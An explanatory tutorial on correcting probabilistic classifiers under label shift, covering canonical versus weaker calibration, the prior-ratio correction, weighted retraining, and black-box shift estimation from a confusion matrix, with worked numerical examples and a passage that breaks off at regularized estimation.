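# Recalibrating a classifier when class frequencies change (label shift)

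## Class frequencies, calibration and label shift

A probabilistic classifier takes an input, such as a chest X-ray, and returns a probability for each class, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Those probabilities depend on both the input and how common each class was in the training data. If the classes later become more or less common and nothing else changes, simple arithmetic can correct the probabilities, with no need to retrain the model or label new cases.

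*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the standard illustration, a hypothetical clinic that trains a pneumonia classifier in August on the previous year's X-rays, when 0.1% of patients had the disease. For several months the classifier flags about 0.1% of patients, but in January it flags 5%. The model is the same, so the patients must have changed, and the obvious explanation is an outbreak. Infected lungs look the same on X-rays as they did in August, but the same shadow now means a higher probability of pneumonia because the disease is more common. The classifier still reflects the earlier 0.1% rate, so it will tend to underestimate the probability of pneumonia in doubtful cases. Lipton and colleagues therefore suspect that the real January rate is above 5%.

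Bayes' rule shows where the rarity enters. Write x for the input and y for the class. Then

p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / p(x).

p(x|y) is the distribution of inputs within each class, and p(y) is how common each class is. A classifier learns p(y|x) as a single number that already depends on August's p(y).

Some vocabulary makes this easier to discuss. The source is the labelled data on which someone trained and validated the classifier (August). The target is the unlabelled data on which they now use it (January). Class frequencies are the share of each class in a population; other texts call them priors, prevalence or the label marginal. With p_s for the source and p_t for the target, the class weight is the ratio

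w(y) = p_t(y) / p_s(y).

If January's true rate were 5%, pneumonia would have a class weight of 0.05/0.001 = 50, and its absence would have a weight of 0.95/0.999, or about 0.95. These ratios are defined only if the source contains every class that occurs in the target, which Lipton and colleagues explicitly assume. For example, a disease absent from the August data has no weight.

### What calibration means, and which kind matters

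This kind of correction starts from the classifier's old probabilities, so those should be calibrated for the source. If a classifier is calibrated, about 70% of the cases that receive a probability of 0.7 turn out positive. The idea comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that compares 123 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%, so those forecasts were a little low. Calibration is a property of a long run of cases, so no single forecast could have revealed this.

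Calibration is also a weaker property than accuracy. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) point out in *Evaluating model calibration in classification* that a model that ignores its input and always returns the class frequencies is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. If the class frequencies change, the same model is no longer calibrated. More generally, Moreo (2025) notes in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that calibration holds relative to a particular distribution, and a classifier is unlikely to stay calibrated when that distribution changes.

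With more than two classes the word splits into several meanings. The demanding one is canonical calibration: among all cases given the same full vector of probabilities, the classes occur with exactly those probabilities. For a classifier f and any vector q that it returns,

P_s(y = j | f(x) = q) = q_j for every class j.

So among the cases that receive (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), the three classes must make up 70%, 10% and 20%. This property is also called *joint*, *full* or *strong* calibration, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025).

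Top-label calibration concerns only the largest probability in each vector. Among all cases where the largest probability is 0.6, the predicted class must be correct 60% of the time. Silva Filho and colleagues call this confidence calibration. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, describe a classifier that predicts disease 1 with probability 0.6 for half of all patients and disease 2 with probability 0.6 for the other half. It is correct for 20% of the first half and 100% of the second. The pooled accuracy is 60%, so the classifier passes, although 0.6 is badly wrong for both halves. Gupta and Ramdas would reserve the name "top-label" for a stricter version, which checks each predicted class separately and which this classifier fails. Their example has only two diseases, so it shows that the pooled version differs from other definitions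 of calibration even for two classes, where both Vaicenavicius and colleagues and Silva Filho and colleagues write that the definitions coincide.

Class-wise calibration considers each class separately. Among all cases where class j receives probability 0.3, for example, class j must occur 30% of the time, whatever the other probabilities in the vector. With two classes this is the same as canonical calibration, since one probability determines the other, but with three it is weaker. Vaicenavicius and colleagues construct a classifier that returns six different vectors equally often and passes both the class-wise and the pooled top-label test. Yet among the cases that receive (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the classes occur at rates of (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The first class occurs twice as often as predicted in this group, but it never occurs in another group where it also receives 0.1, so the errors cancel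 in the average.

Label shift undoes such cancellations because it changes how much each group counts. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) give an example in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*. Three classes are equally common in the source, and the classifier is class-wise calibrated but not canonically calibrated. In the target, the class frequencies are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the true class weights are 2.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The maximum-likelihood estimate, one of the two main ways of finding the weights from unlabelled data, is about 2.51, 0.24 and 0.25. Garg and colleagues calculated this for the whole population rather than a sample, so more data would not remove the error.

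Canonical calibration is therefore the kind to aim for, but it is the hardest to confirm. Checking it requires many cases with nearly the same full probability vector, and these quickly become scarce as classes are added. Gupta and Ramdas put the practical limit at four or five classes. Beyond that, people settle for a recalibration method that they hope comes close to canonical calibration.

### Label shift and the two other shifts

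Label shift, also called prior probability shift, is the situation of the January clinic. The class frequencies change, and the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same:

p_t(y) ≠ p_s(y), but p_t(x|y) = p_s(x|y) for every x and y.

Covariate shift swaps the roles of inputs and classes in label shift, so the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while p(y|x), the probability of each class given the input, stays the same. In concept shift, p(y|x) changes because the relation between inputs and classes has changed, as when doctors adopt a new definition of a disease. Label shift can also change p(y|x), but only through the class frequencies.

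Under label shift, p(y|x) changes only because p(y) does, which makes the change predictable enough to correct from unlabelled data. For covariate shift, Moreo describes recalibrating on the labelled source cases, weighting each by p_t(x)/p_s(x), a ratio that can be estimated without target labels. Under concept shift, the new p(y|x) cannot be estimated from unlabelled data alone without a further assumption about how it changed. Lipton and colleagues consider a classifier that predicts pneumonia only from whether the patient coughs. Someone who wrongly assumes covariate shift would hold the probability of pneumonia given a cough fixed during an epidemic, when it may rise sharply.

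Under label shift, the inputs within each class keep their distribution, so anything computed from those inputs, including the classifier's score, also keeps its distribution within each class. Lipton and colleagues prove this as a short lemma. Correcting an X-ray classifier therefore doesn't require a model of the X-rays themselves. It is enough to know how often each class receives each score, which can be estimated from labelled source data.

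### When classes cause inputs

Whether label shift is a plausible assumption depends on how the data came about. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) tie it to the direction of cause and effect. If the class causes the input, then p(x|y) describes the mechanism that produces the input, and p(y) describes how often each class occurs. They assume that the two are independent, so that a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. Predicting the class from the input then means predicting a cause from its effect, which they call anticausal prediction. Prevalence doesn't affect the relationship from cause to effect, so when only the prevalence of a disease shifts, the old model for predicting symptoms from the disease still works, apart from some loss of statistical efficiency (*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*,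 2026).

Handwritten digits, the example Schölkopf and colleagues use, are a plausible case of label shift. A person intends to write a 7, and that intention produces the image. If a new batch of forms contains more 7s, they should still look like the earlier 7s. The same reasoning applies to a common practice in computer vision, where developers train a model on equal numbers of every class and then deploy it where some classes are much more common than others.

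Skin cancer is another example, provided that the labels come from a biopsy. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, treat the biopsy result as a proxy for the disease, which causes the lesion's appearance. They suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. A pathologist's finding would not, because it is based on the tissue.

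The same test no longer supports label shift if the same photographs are labelled by a doctor's visual judgment. In a routine examination, the doctor looks at the lesion and records "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant". Editing the picture could change that record, so the image causes the label. Suppose the clinic starts to see different kinds of lesion while its doctors judge them as before. The rule from image to label stays fixed, which is covariate shift, but the mix of images labelled "suspicious" will generally change, which violates the label shift assumption.

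Label shift may not hold even when the class causes the inputs. Doctors send a lesion for biopsy only if it looks suspicious, so the biopsied melanomas in a dataset are the ones that looked bad. A classifier trained on biopsied lesions can face label shift when it moves to another clinic with the same referral habits, but if someone applies it to every mole in the population, the inputs within each class change as well. A single cause can also change both the class frequencies and how each class looks. Castro and colleagues mention brain scans from a population with a different age profile, where both the frequencies of tumour types and the look of the brains differ. Label shift is often a decent approximation in medicine, but someone who knows how the data arose has to justify it for each dataset.

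### A classifier with three scores

Suppose a classifier tests for a disease and returns a score of "high", "middle" or "low". The source has 1,000 labelled cases, 200 of them positive. We assign each score a probability equal to the share of positives among the source cases that received it, so the classifier is canonically calibrated on the source by construction. In the target, half of all cases are positive.

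| Score | Source positives | Source negatives | Probability from the source | Share of target cases | True rate in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 120 | 40 | 0.75 | 0.325 | 0.923 |
| Middle | 60 | 240 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Low | 20 | 520 | 0.037 | 0.375 | 0.133 |

The last two columns follow from label shift alone. Of the source positives, 60% score high, 30% middle and 10% low. Of the negatives, 5% score high, 30% middle and 65% low. These percentages are the same in the target. Among 1,000 target cases, the 500 positives split into 300, 150 and 50, and the 500 negatives into 25, 150 and 325. The high group therefore has 325 cases, of which 300 are positive, a rate of 0.923. The rates for the other two groups are calculated the same way.

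The old probabilities are now too low in every group. The low group may be the most worrying, because a doctor who sends all those patients home expects to miss the disease in one of every 27 but actually misses it in two of every 15. The middle score is equally common among positives and negatives, so it is not evidence for either, and its correct probability is the frequency of the disease, which was 0.20 before and is 0.50 now.

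Whoever runs the test in the target sees only the shares of the three scores, not the true rates. The shares were 0.16, 0.30 and 0.54 in the source and are now 0.325, 0.30 and 0.375. Although they have clearly changed, averaging the old probabilities over the target cases gives a disease frequency of only about 0.32, when the true frequency is 0.50. This is a small example of the January clinic's problem.

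Correcting for label shift takes four steps, in a fixed order. The first is to calibrate the classifier on labelled source data, since any error there carries into the corrected probabilities. The second is to estimate the target's class frequencies from the classifier's scores on unlabelled target data, then divide them by the source frequencies to get the class weights, which in this example should be 2.5 for positives and 0.625 for negatives. The third is to multiply each class's old probability by its weight and rescale the results to sum to one. The last is to check the result against the target data, because the first three steps produce plausible-looking probabilities even if the change wasn't label shift.

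## Correcting probabilities when the new class frequencies are known

Suppose someone already knows how common each class is in the target, for instance from a disease registry. Correcting the classifier's output then takes one multiplication per class and a rescaling. The formula comes from writing Bayes' rule once for each population. For the target,

p_t(y|x) = p_t(x|y) · p_t(y) / p_t(x).

Under label shift p_t(x|y) equals p_s(x|y), and Bayes' rule for the source, rearranged, gives p_s(x|y) = p_s(y|x) · p_s(x) / p_s(y). Substituting this into the first equation gives

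p_t(y|x) = [p_s(x) / p_t(x)] · w(y) · p_s(y|x).

The factor in square brackets looks like trouble, because nobody knows how likely a particular X-ray is in either population. But it is the same for every class, and the probabilities have to sum to one, so it cancels:

p_t(y|x) = w(y) · p_s(y|x) / Σ_k w(k) · p_s(k|x),

where the sum runs over all classes k. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the correction in this way, and they already called it well known.

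The source frequencies in w(y) have to be those of the data used to calibrate the probabilities. If a team trains on equal numbers of each class but calibrates on a validation set with 20% positives, the source frequency of positives is 0.2. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, estimate the source frequencies by averaging the calibrated probabilities over held-out source data, rather than by counting labels. The two methods agree if the calibration is good, but differ if it leaves the probabilities for some classes systematically too high or too low. In that case, counting labels gave poor results in experiments where the target frequencies also had to be estimated.

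### Two classes: multiply the odds

With two classes, dividing the formula for one class by the formula for the other removes the sum:

p_t(1|x) / p_t(0|x) = [w(1) / w(0)] · p_s(1|x) / p_s(0|x).

The correction multiplies everyone's odds by the same constant. In the three-score example, the disease frequency rises from 0.20 to 0.50, the weights are 2.5 and 0.625, and the constant is 2.5/0.625 = 4. A high score had a probability of 0.75, or odds of 3. The correction raises the odds to 12, which is a probability of 12/13, or 0.923. For the middle score, the odds rise from 1/4 to 1 and the probability from 0.20 to 0.50. For the low score, the odds rise from 1/26 to 4/26 and the probability from 0.037 to 0.133. All three corrected probabilities match the true rates in the target.

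Multiplying every patient's odds by the same factor keeps the patients in the same order of risk. (With three or more classes the order can change, because the rescaling depends on how each patient's remaining probability is divided among the other classes.) The correction does change which patients fall above a fixed threshold. An old probability of 0.2 becomes 0.5 after correction, so with a threshold of 0.5, every patient whose old probability was between 0.2 and 0.5 moves from negative to positive.

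In the example, the middle group's corrected probability is exactly 0.5. Among 1,000 target cases, treating only the high group as positive gives 25 false alarms and 200 missed cases. Adding the middle group gives 175 false alarms and 50 missed cases. Both choices produce 225 errors, as expected when the probability is 0.5, but no doctor would consider them equivalent. If missing the disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.1. The correction then changes the decision for the low group, because it raises that group's probability from 0.037 to 0.133.

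Saerens and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy with an artificial two-class dataset. They trained a small neural network on 500 cases of each class and tested it on sets of 1,000 cases in which the first class made up between 10% and 90%, repeating the experiment ten times. At either extreme, always guessing the more common class would be right 90% of the time. When the first class made up 10% of cases, the uncorrected network classified 90.1% correctly, and correcting with the true frequencies raised this to 94.0%. When it made up 90%, the correction raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.0%. For frequencies between 40% and 60%, the gain was at most 0.2 points. The correction can only change decisions for cases near the threshold, and when the shift is small, few cases are close enough.

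### Why canonical calibration is enough

The derivation used p_s(y|x), the true probability of each class given the full input, which real classifiers rarely return. The three-score test doesn't return it, since it gives the same probability to hundreds of patients who differ in many ways. The correction still worked because the test was canonically calibrated.

To prove this in general, let f be a canonically calibrated classifier and take all the cases for which it returns the vector q. By the lemma of Lipton and colleagues, each class receives this vector equally often in both populations: P_t(f(x) = q | y) = P_s(f(x) = q | y). Bayes' rule, applied to q in place of x, then gives

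P_t(y | f(x) = q) ∝ p_t(y) · P_s(f(x) = q | y) = w(y) · p_s(y) · P_s(f(x) = q | y) ∝ w(y) · P_s(y | f(x) = q).

The sign ∝ means "equal up to a factor that is the same for every class". Canonical calibration says that the last probability is q_y. Hence

P_t(y = j | f(x) = q) = w(j) · q_j / Σ_k w(k) · q_k.

The right-hand side is the corrected output, so among target cases with the old vector q, the classes occur at exactly the corrected rates. If two old vectors give the same corrected vector, which is possible only when some weight is zero, both groups have the same class rates, and so does their union. The corrected classifier is therefore canonically calibrated on the target.

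The correction calibrates the classifier's probabilities for the new population, but a crude classifier remains crude because patients it gave the same score still get the same corrected probability.

### Why top-label calibration is not

Weaker kinds of calibration don't carry over. For example, a classifier might give every case the vector (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) when the three classes actually occur at rates of (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). It always predicts the first class with probability 0.6 and is correct 60% of the time, so it passes the top-label test, even in the stricter version that Gupta and Ramdas prefer. The other two probabilities are wrong, but that test doesn't measure them.

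If the class frequencies then change to (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), the weights are 0.5, 1 and 2. Multiplying the old probabilities by these weights gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, which rescale to (0.375, 0.375, 0.25). The true rates are (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), so the corrected probabilities rank the most common class as the least likely, even though the weights are exactly right. The errors in the old probabilities didn't affect the top prediction before the shift, but they do now that the third class is the most common.

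Class-wise calibration isn't enough either. The six-vector classifier of Vaicenavicius and colleagues is class-wise calibrated, but it predicts (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) for a group of inputs whose true class rates are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). If the first class has four times the weight of each of the other two, the formula gives that class a probability of 0.4/1.3, or about 0.31, while its true rate after the shift is 0.8/1.6 = 0.5.

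So the correction needs canonical calibration, which is the hardest kind to confirm. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of samples needed to distinguish a canonically calibrated classifier from one that is far from calibrated grows exponentially with the number of classes. When there are many classes, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, suggest the more modest goal of returning a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Labelled source cases determine how large the sets must be, so a change in class frequencies can invalidate this guarantee too. In a simulation with three classes, ordinary sets missed the chosen probability after a shift, even with the best possible classifier. Weighting each source case by its class weight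 restores the guarantee if the weights are exact, and it doesn't require calibrated probabilities. But the guarantee is an average over all cases, so it doesn't give a doctor the risk for a particular patient.

### Where the frequencies come from, and what a wrong one costs

Sometimes the training data has unusual class frequencies by design. In a case-control study, for example, investigators may recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease. A classifier trained on such data gives probabilities that reflect a prevalence of 50%. If 1% of the people who will take the test have the disease, the odds should be multiplied by 1/99, so a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.083. Developers create the same situation when they artificially balance their training data. As Saerens and colleagues note, the method requires that people be selected for the training set only by their class, not by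 their measurements. An investigator who picks especially clear-cut cases violates this requirement, because doing so also changes p(x|y).

The new class frequencies usually come from an outside source. Public health agencies publish surveillance data, and in screening programmes the expected prevalence is known and usually similar at sites with similar populations, according to *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*. The prevalence has to describe the people who take the test, so the figure for a whole city is wrong for a clinic whose patients come because they are coughing.

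An error in this figure multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, the assumed odds of the disease divided by its true odds. Even a small error therefore matters when the disease is rare. Assuming 1% when the truth is 2% roughly halves every patient's odds, while assuming 50% when the truth is 51% lowers them by only about 4%.

For the three-score test, whose true target frequency is 0.50, the fifth column of the table gives the average squared difference between the reported probability and the true rate. The last column gives the cost per 1,000 patients at a threshold of 0.1, where a false alarm counts as 1 and a missed case as 9.

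| Assumed frequency | High | Middle | Low | Squared error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (no correction) | 0.750 | 0.20 | 0.037 | 0.040 | 625 |
| 0.40 | 0.889 | 0.40 | 0.093 | 0.004 | 625 |
| 0.50 (true) | 0.923 | 0.50 | 0.133 | 0 | 500 |
| 0.60 | 0.947 | 0.60 | 0.188 | 0.004 | 500 |
| 0.80 | 0.980 | 0.80 | 0.381 | 0.051 | 500 |

Assuming a prevalence of 0.40 removes about 90% of the squared error but doesn't improve the decisions. The low group ends up at 0.093, just under the threshold, so the doctors still send it home and miss 50 cases they should have caught. Assuming 0.80 leads to the right decisions at this threshold, but the probabilities are worse than with no correction. Whether a rough figure is good enough therefore depends on where the thresholds are. Anyone unsure of the prevalence can run the formula with a low and a high guess and see whether any decision changes.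 Even when no decision changes, any guess between the old frequency and the true one brings every probability closer to its true value.

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau and colleagues (2023) studied how much prevalence shifts matter in practice, using 30 medical image classification tasks. They varied the imbalance ratio (the frequency of the most common class divided by that of the rarest) from 1 to 10. They report that their method, which used the new prevalences but no new labels, led to better decisions and more reliable performance estimates than current practice.

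Godau and colleagues got these results by refitting the final stage of each classifier on labelled source data, with every case weighted by its class weight, rather than by applying the formula alone. The refit divides the network's raw scores by one number, the temperature, and adds a constant, or bias, for each class. The formula is the special case with a temperature of 1 and a bias of log w(y), because adding log w(y) to a raw score multiplies the resulting probability by w(y) before rescaling. A refit can also repair poor calibration, which may account for some of the improvement.

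### Retraining on weighted examples

The older alternative is to retrain the model with each source case's loss multiplied by its class weight. Under label shift, the weighted average loss on the source is an unbiased estimate of the loss on the target. In the three-score example, each positive counts 2.5 times and each negative 0.625 times, so the 120 positives and 40 negatives with a high score count as 300 and 25. The weighted proportion of positives is then 300/325, or 0.923, which matches the formula's result.

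For simple models, weighted retraining can also move errors to where they matter less. For example, a straight line fitted to curved data has to be wrong somewhere, but the weights affect where. Correcting the outputs cannot do this because it leaves the fitted model unchanged. Lipton and colleagues recommended weighted retraining for deep networks too, once the weights had been estimated.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, then found that the weights can lose their effect. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 images of each, and weighted the two classes by ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights changed the predictions a lot. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images classified as dogs was no longer clearly related to the weights. On average, 82% of the 17 differently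 weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, whereas networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. Each of the 17 predictions was a majority vote of nine networks, which favors agreement, but weights as extreme as 256:1 should still have produced far more disagreement.

If every image is clearly a cat or a dog, the best prediction doesn't depend on the weights. To test classes that overlap, Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels in each class, and the weights still had little effect. L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Removing examples of one class did change the predictions, so they suggest that as an alternative when the training set is large enough.

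The effect of the weights fades because a large network can fit every training example and then keep lowering the usual cross-entropy loss by making its scores more extreme. For linear models, the boundary then approaches the one with the widest margin between the classes, which depends only on where the examples lie. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, point out that a weight of 3 is the same as including an example three times, and that copies don't move the widest-margin boundary. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, worked out the theory behind the fading effect, including for nonlinear networks.

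Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the shape of the loss. For an example with margin m, cross-entropy eventually falls like e^(−m), and a weight w turns this into e^(−(m − log w)). The weight only shifts the margin by log w, which becomes negligible as the margins grow. If the loss falls like 1/m instead, the weight rescales the margin, so its effect persists. With such a loss, weighted training beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. But in their theoretical analysis, the test error is small when the weight is the cube of the usual one. Cubing the weight may be a good way to find a boundary, but it gives no reason to expect calibrated probabilities for the target.

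Stopping early is the simpler remedy. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Without weights, the network separated the two common digits by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it had learned all four more evenly by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weighted and unweighted training reach the same solution, so the weights change only the order of learning. This explains why people who fine-tune a language model for three or four passes may see weights work well, even though Byrd and Lipton needed more than 100 passes for the effect of extreme weights to settle. But stopping early makes the result depend on when training stops, which has nothing to do with how common the classes are.

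The output correction avoids this because it applies the weights after training, so further optimization can't undo them. It also takes only seconds, so a hospital can repeat it whenever the prevalence changes. But the extreme scores that weaken the effect of the weights during training can also weaken the correction, so the network needs to be calibrated first. For example, if an overconfident network outputs 0.01 for a group in which 20% are ill, multiplying the odds by 4 gives 0.039, when the true rate in the target population is 0.50.

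## Estimating the new frequencies from a confusion matrix

Counting a classifier's predictions on the target usually gives the wrong estimate of the new class frequencies. This method is called "classify and count". Suppose the three-score test predicts "positive" for a high score and "negative" for the other two. It then classifies 32.5% of target cases as positive, although 50% are positive.

The test catches 60% of the positives (its true-positive rate) and wrongly flags 5% of the negatives (its false-positive rate). If a share π of the target is positive, the expected share of positive predictions is

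0.6π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.05 + 0.55π.

The count therefore rises by only 0.55 points for every point of real increase. The two kinds of error cancel when 11% of cases are positive. Below that the count is too high, and above it the count is too low. Under label shift both rates stay the same as in the source, so we can solve for π:

π = (0.325 − 0.05) / (0.6 − 0.05) = 0.5.

The same formula shows why the share of patients flagged at the clinic in January may understate the pneumonia rate. Suppose the classifier catches half of all pneumonia cases. In August, when 0.1% of patients were ill, it flagged 0.1% of patients, so it must have wrongly flagged about 0.05% of the healthy ones. If it flags 5% in January, the estimated pneumonia rate is (0.05 − 0.0005)/(0.5 − 0.0005), or 9.9%, almost twice the share flagged.

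Epidemiologists faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did, because screening tests also produce false positives and false negatives. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) credits the two-class formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their own paper that Buck and Gart had used the idea in epidemiology in 1966. Forman's 2008 version is called "adjusted classify and count", and Moreo describes black-box shift estimation (BBSE), the method of Lipton and colleagues, as a later rediscovery of it. Lipton and colleagues added an analysis of the method's errors and showed that it works with modern image classifiers.

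### From two rates to a matrix

With more classes there is one equation for each predicted class. Let C_ij be the share of source cases that belong to class j and receive prediction i. These shares form the confusion matrix C. Under label shift, the corresponding share in the target is C_ij · w(j), because class j has become w(j) times as common while its members still receive each prediction at the same rate. Adding over the true classes gives the share μ_i of target cases with prediction i:

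μ_i = Σ_j C_ij · w(j), or μ = Cw.

BBSE measures C on labelled source data and μ on unlabelled target data, then solves for the weights, w = C⁻¹μ. For the three-score test, the two equations are

0.325 = 0.12 w(1) + 0.04 w(0)
0.675 = 0.08 w(1) + 0.76 w(0),

and the solution is w(1) = 2.5 and w(0) = 0.625, as it should be. The labelled cases should not be the ones that trained the classifier, since it probably makes fewer mistakes on those. Lipton and colleagues split their labelled data in half for this reason. They consider reusing the training data a workable shortcut when there is plenty of it, but they can't say how large the resulting bias is.

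This hard version uses only the predicted class, while the soft version uses the average predicted probability. In the example, the average probability is 0.514 for source positives, 0.122 for source negatives and 0.318 for the target, so the estimate is again (0.318 − 0.122)/(0.514 − 0.122) = 0.5. The soft version helps when a class is so rare in the source that the classifier never predicts it. The hard matrix then has a row of zeros and no inverse, but the classifier may still give that class a higher probability for its true members than for other examples.

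Neither version needs a calibrated or even an accurate classifier, because the confusion matrix records its mistakes. For example, a classifier that labels every positive as negative and every negative as positive has a true-positive rate of 0 and a false-positive rate of 1. The formula then returns one minus the fraction of examples predicted positive, which is the correct frequency of positives. But BBSE cannot use a classifier whose predictions have the same distribution for two classes, because changing the balance between those classes would not change how often it predicts each label.

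Lipton and colleagues suggest that the matrix is invertible if members of each class receive that class's prediction more often than members of any other class do. This is true for two or three classes, but it can fail for four. Consider a classifier with these rates:

| True class | Predicts 1 | Predicts 2 | Predicts 3 | Predicts 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
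| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

It meets the condition, but each prediction occurs 25% of the time both for a target made up equally of classes 1 and 2 and for one made up equally of classes 3 and 4. BBSE cannot distinguish these two populations, however much data it has. Checking the matrix itself is safer and requires only labelled source data.

### How noise grows

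Even when the confusion matrix has an inverse, the estimated frequencies can be too noisy to be of much use. With 1,000 target cases, the share of positive predictions in the example has a standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) of √(0.325 · 0.675/1000), or 1.5 percentage points. Dividing by 0.55, the difference between the true and false positive rates, gives the estimated frequency a standard error of 2.7 points. The soft version has a slightly lower standard error, 2.5 points, because it also uses the difference between middle and low scores.

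Suppose the rates are instead 0.30 and 0.25. The count is about as precise as before, but dividing by their difference, 0.05, gives a standard error of 28 points. Reducing the standard error to 2.7 points again would take about 110,000 target cases.

These figures treat the two rates as known. If the rates are estimated from the 1,000 labelled source cases, they have sampling error too, and the standard error in the original example rises from 2.7 to 4.2 points. Unlimited target data would lower it only to 3.2 points. Most of the remaining error comes from the true-positive rate, which is estimated from only 200 positives, so labelling more source positives would help more than collecting more target cases.

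For the general case, Lipton and colleagues prove that BBSE is consistent. If label shift holds, the source contains every target class and the matrix is invertible, the estimated weights approach the true ones as both samples grow. They also bound the error. With n labelled source cases, m target cases and k classes, there is a constant c such that

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c/σ²) · (‖w‖² · log n / n + k · log m / m)

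with probability at least 1 − 3k/n¹⁰ − 2k/m¹⁰, as long as n > 80 log(n)/σ².

The left-hand side is the squared error of the estimated weights, summed over all classes. On the right, the first term in the brackets comes from noise in the confusion matrix and the second from noise in the target counts. ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, which grows with the shift. In the example it is 6.6, and it would be 2 if the class frequencies had not changed.

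σ is the smallest singular value of C. The theorem's statement has "eigenvalue", but the proof uses the singular value. When the weights change by a given amount, the predictions change by at least σ times that amount. If σ is close to zero, two very different sets of weights can produce almost the same predictions. For a perfect classifier, σ equals the source frequency of the rarest class, so the bound is still loose if some class is very rare in the source.

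The bound is a poor guide to how much data to collect. In the example, σ is about 0.115, so the guarantee applies only from around 67,000 labelled cases, although 1,000 give a usable estimate. The bound is more useful for comparing source datasets and classifiers. Lipton and colleagues recommend building a source dataset with equal class frequencies where possible, and choosing the classifier with the largest σ.

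### Testing for a shift, and the original experiments

The same equations can be used to test whether the class frequencies have changed. If the matrix is invertible and label shift is the only possible change, the two populations have the same class frequencies exactly when they have the same distribution of predictions. So Lipton and colleagues compare the classifier's outputs on held-out source data with its outputs on target data, using a standard two-sample test such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov. Comparing one-dimensional outputs is much easier than comparing images.

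They tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, split into training, validation and test sets of 20,000 images each. They removed a fraction of the 5s from the training and validation sets and trained a small network for five passes through the data. When they removed nothing, the test raised false alarms at the expected rate. When they removed half of the 5s, it detected the change more often than a leading test that compared the images directly. More training made the network's outputs more sensitive to the shift. Other kinds of shift can also change the predictions, so a positive result doesn't establish that label shift is the cause.

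To test the estimates, Lipton and colleagues drew random target frequencies for MNIST at three levels of shift and compared BBSE with kernel mean matching, which weights the source images to resemble the target images. Kernel mean matching needs a matrix with a row and a column for every image, so they could not run it on more than about 8,000 images. BBSE had no such limit, and its error fell faster as the datasets grew.

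Experiments with black box shift estimation (BBSE) on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, varied the share of one class from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points. They also used 20 random sets of target frequencies at each of several levels of shift. Retraining with the estimated weights improved accuracy over the unweighted classifier. All the shifts came from resampling the data, so label shift held by construction. The experiments show that BBSE can recover the weights when label shift holds, but they don't show how often it holds in practice.

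### Negative frequencies and regularization

Solving the linear system can give a negative frequency. If the three-score test flags 43 of 1,000 target cases, fewer than the 50 expected from false positives alone, the estimated frequency is (0.043 − 0.05)/0.55, or −1.3%. When the true frequency is 1%, about one in five samples of 1,000 cases gives a negative estimate.

Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero, because a negative weight would make retraining favor errors on that class. Zero is safe for retraining but drastic for correcting probabilities, because a class with weight zero gets a corrected probability of zero for every patient, even those with a high score for it. Replacing negative weights with zero also leaves frequencies that add up to more than one, so they need rescaling. If a few classes are hard to tell apart, Lipton and colleagues suggest merging them,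 which loses their separate frequencies but can keep the estimates for the other classes usable.

Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, deal with the noise before it produces extreme weights. Their method, RLLS, estimates how far each weight is from 1, θ = w − 1. Let b be the target's predicted-class shares minus the source's. Then Cθ = b, and RLLS chooses the θ that minimizes

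‖Cθ − b‖ + Δ‖θ‖.

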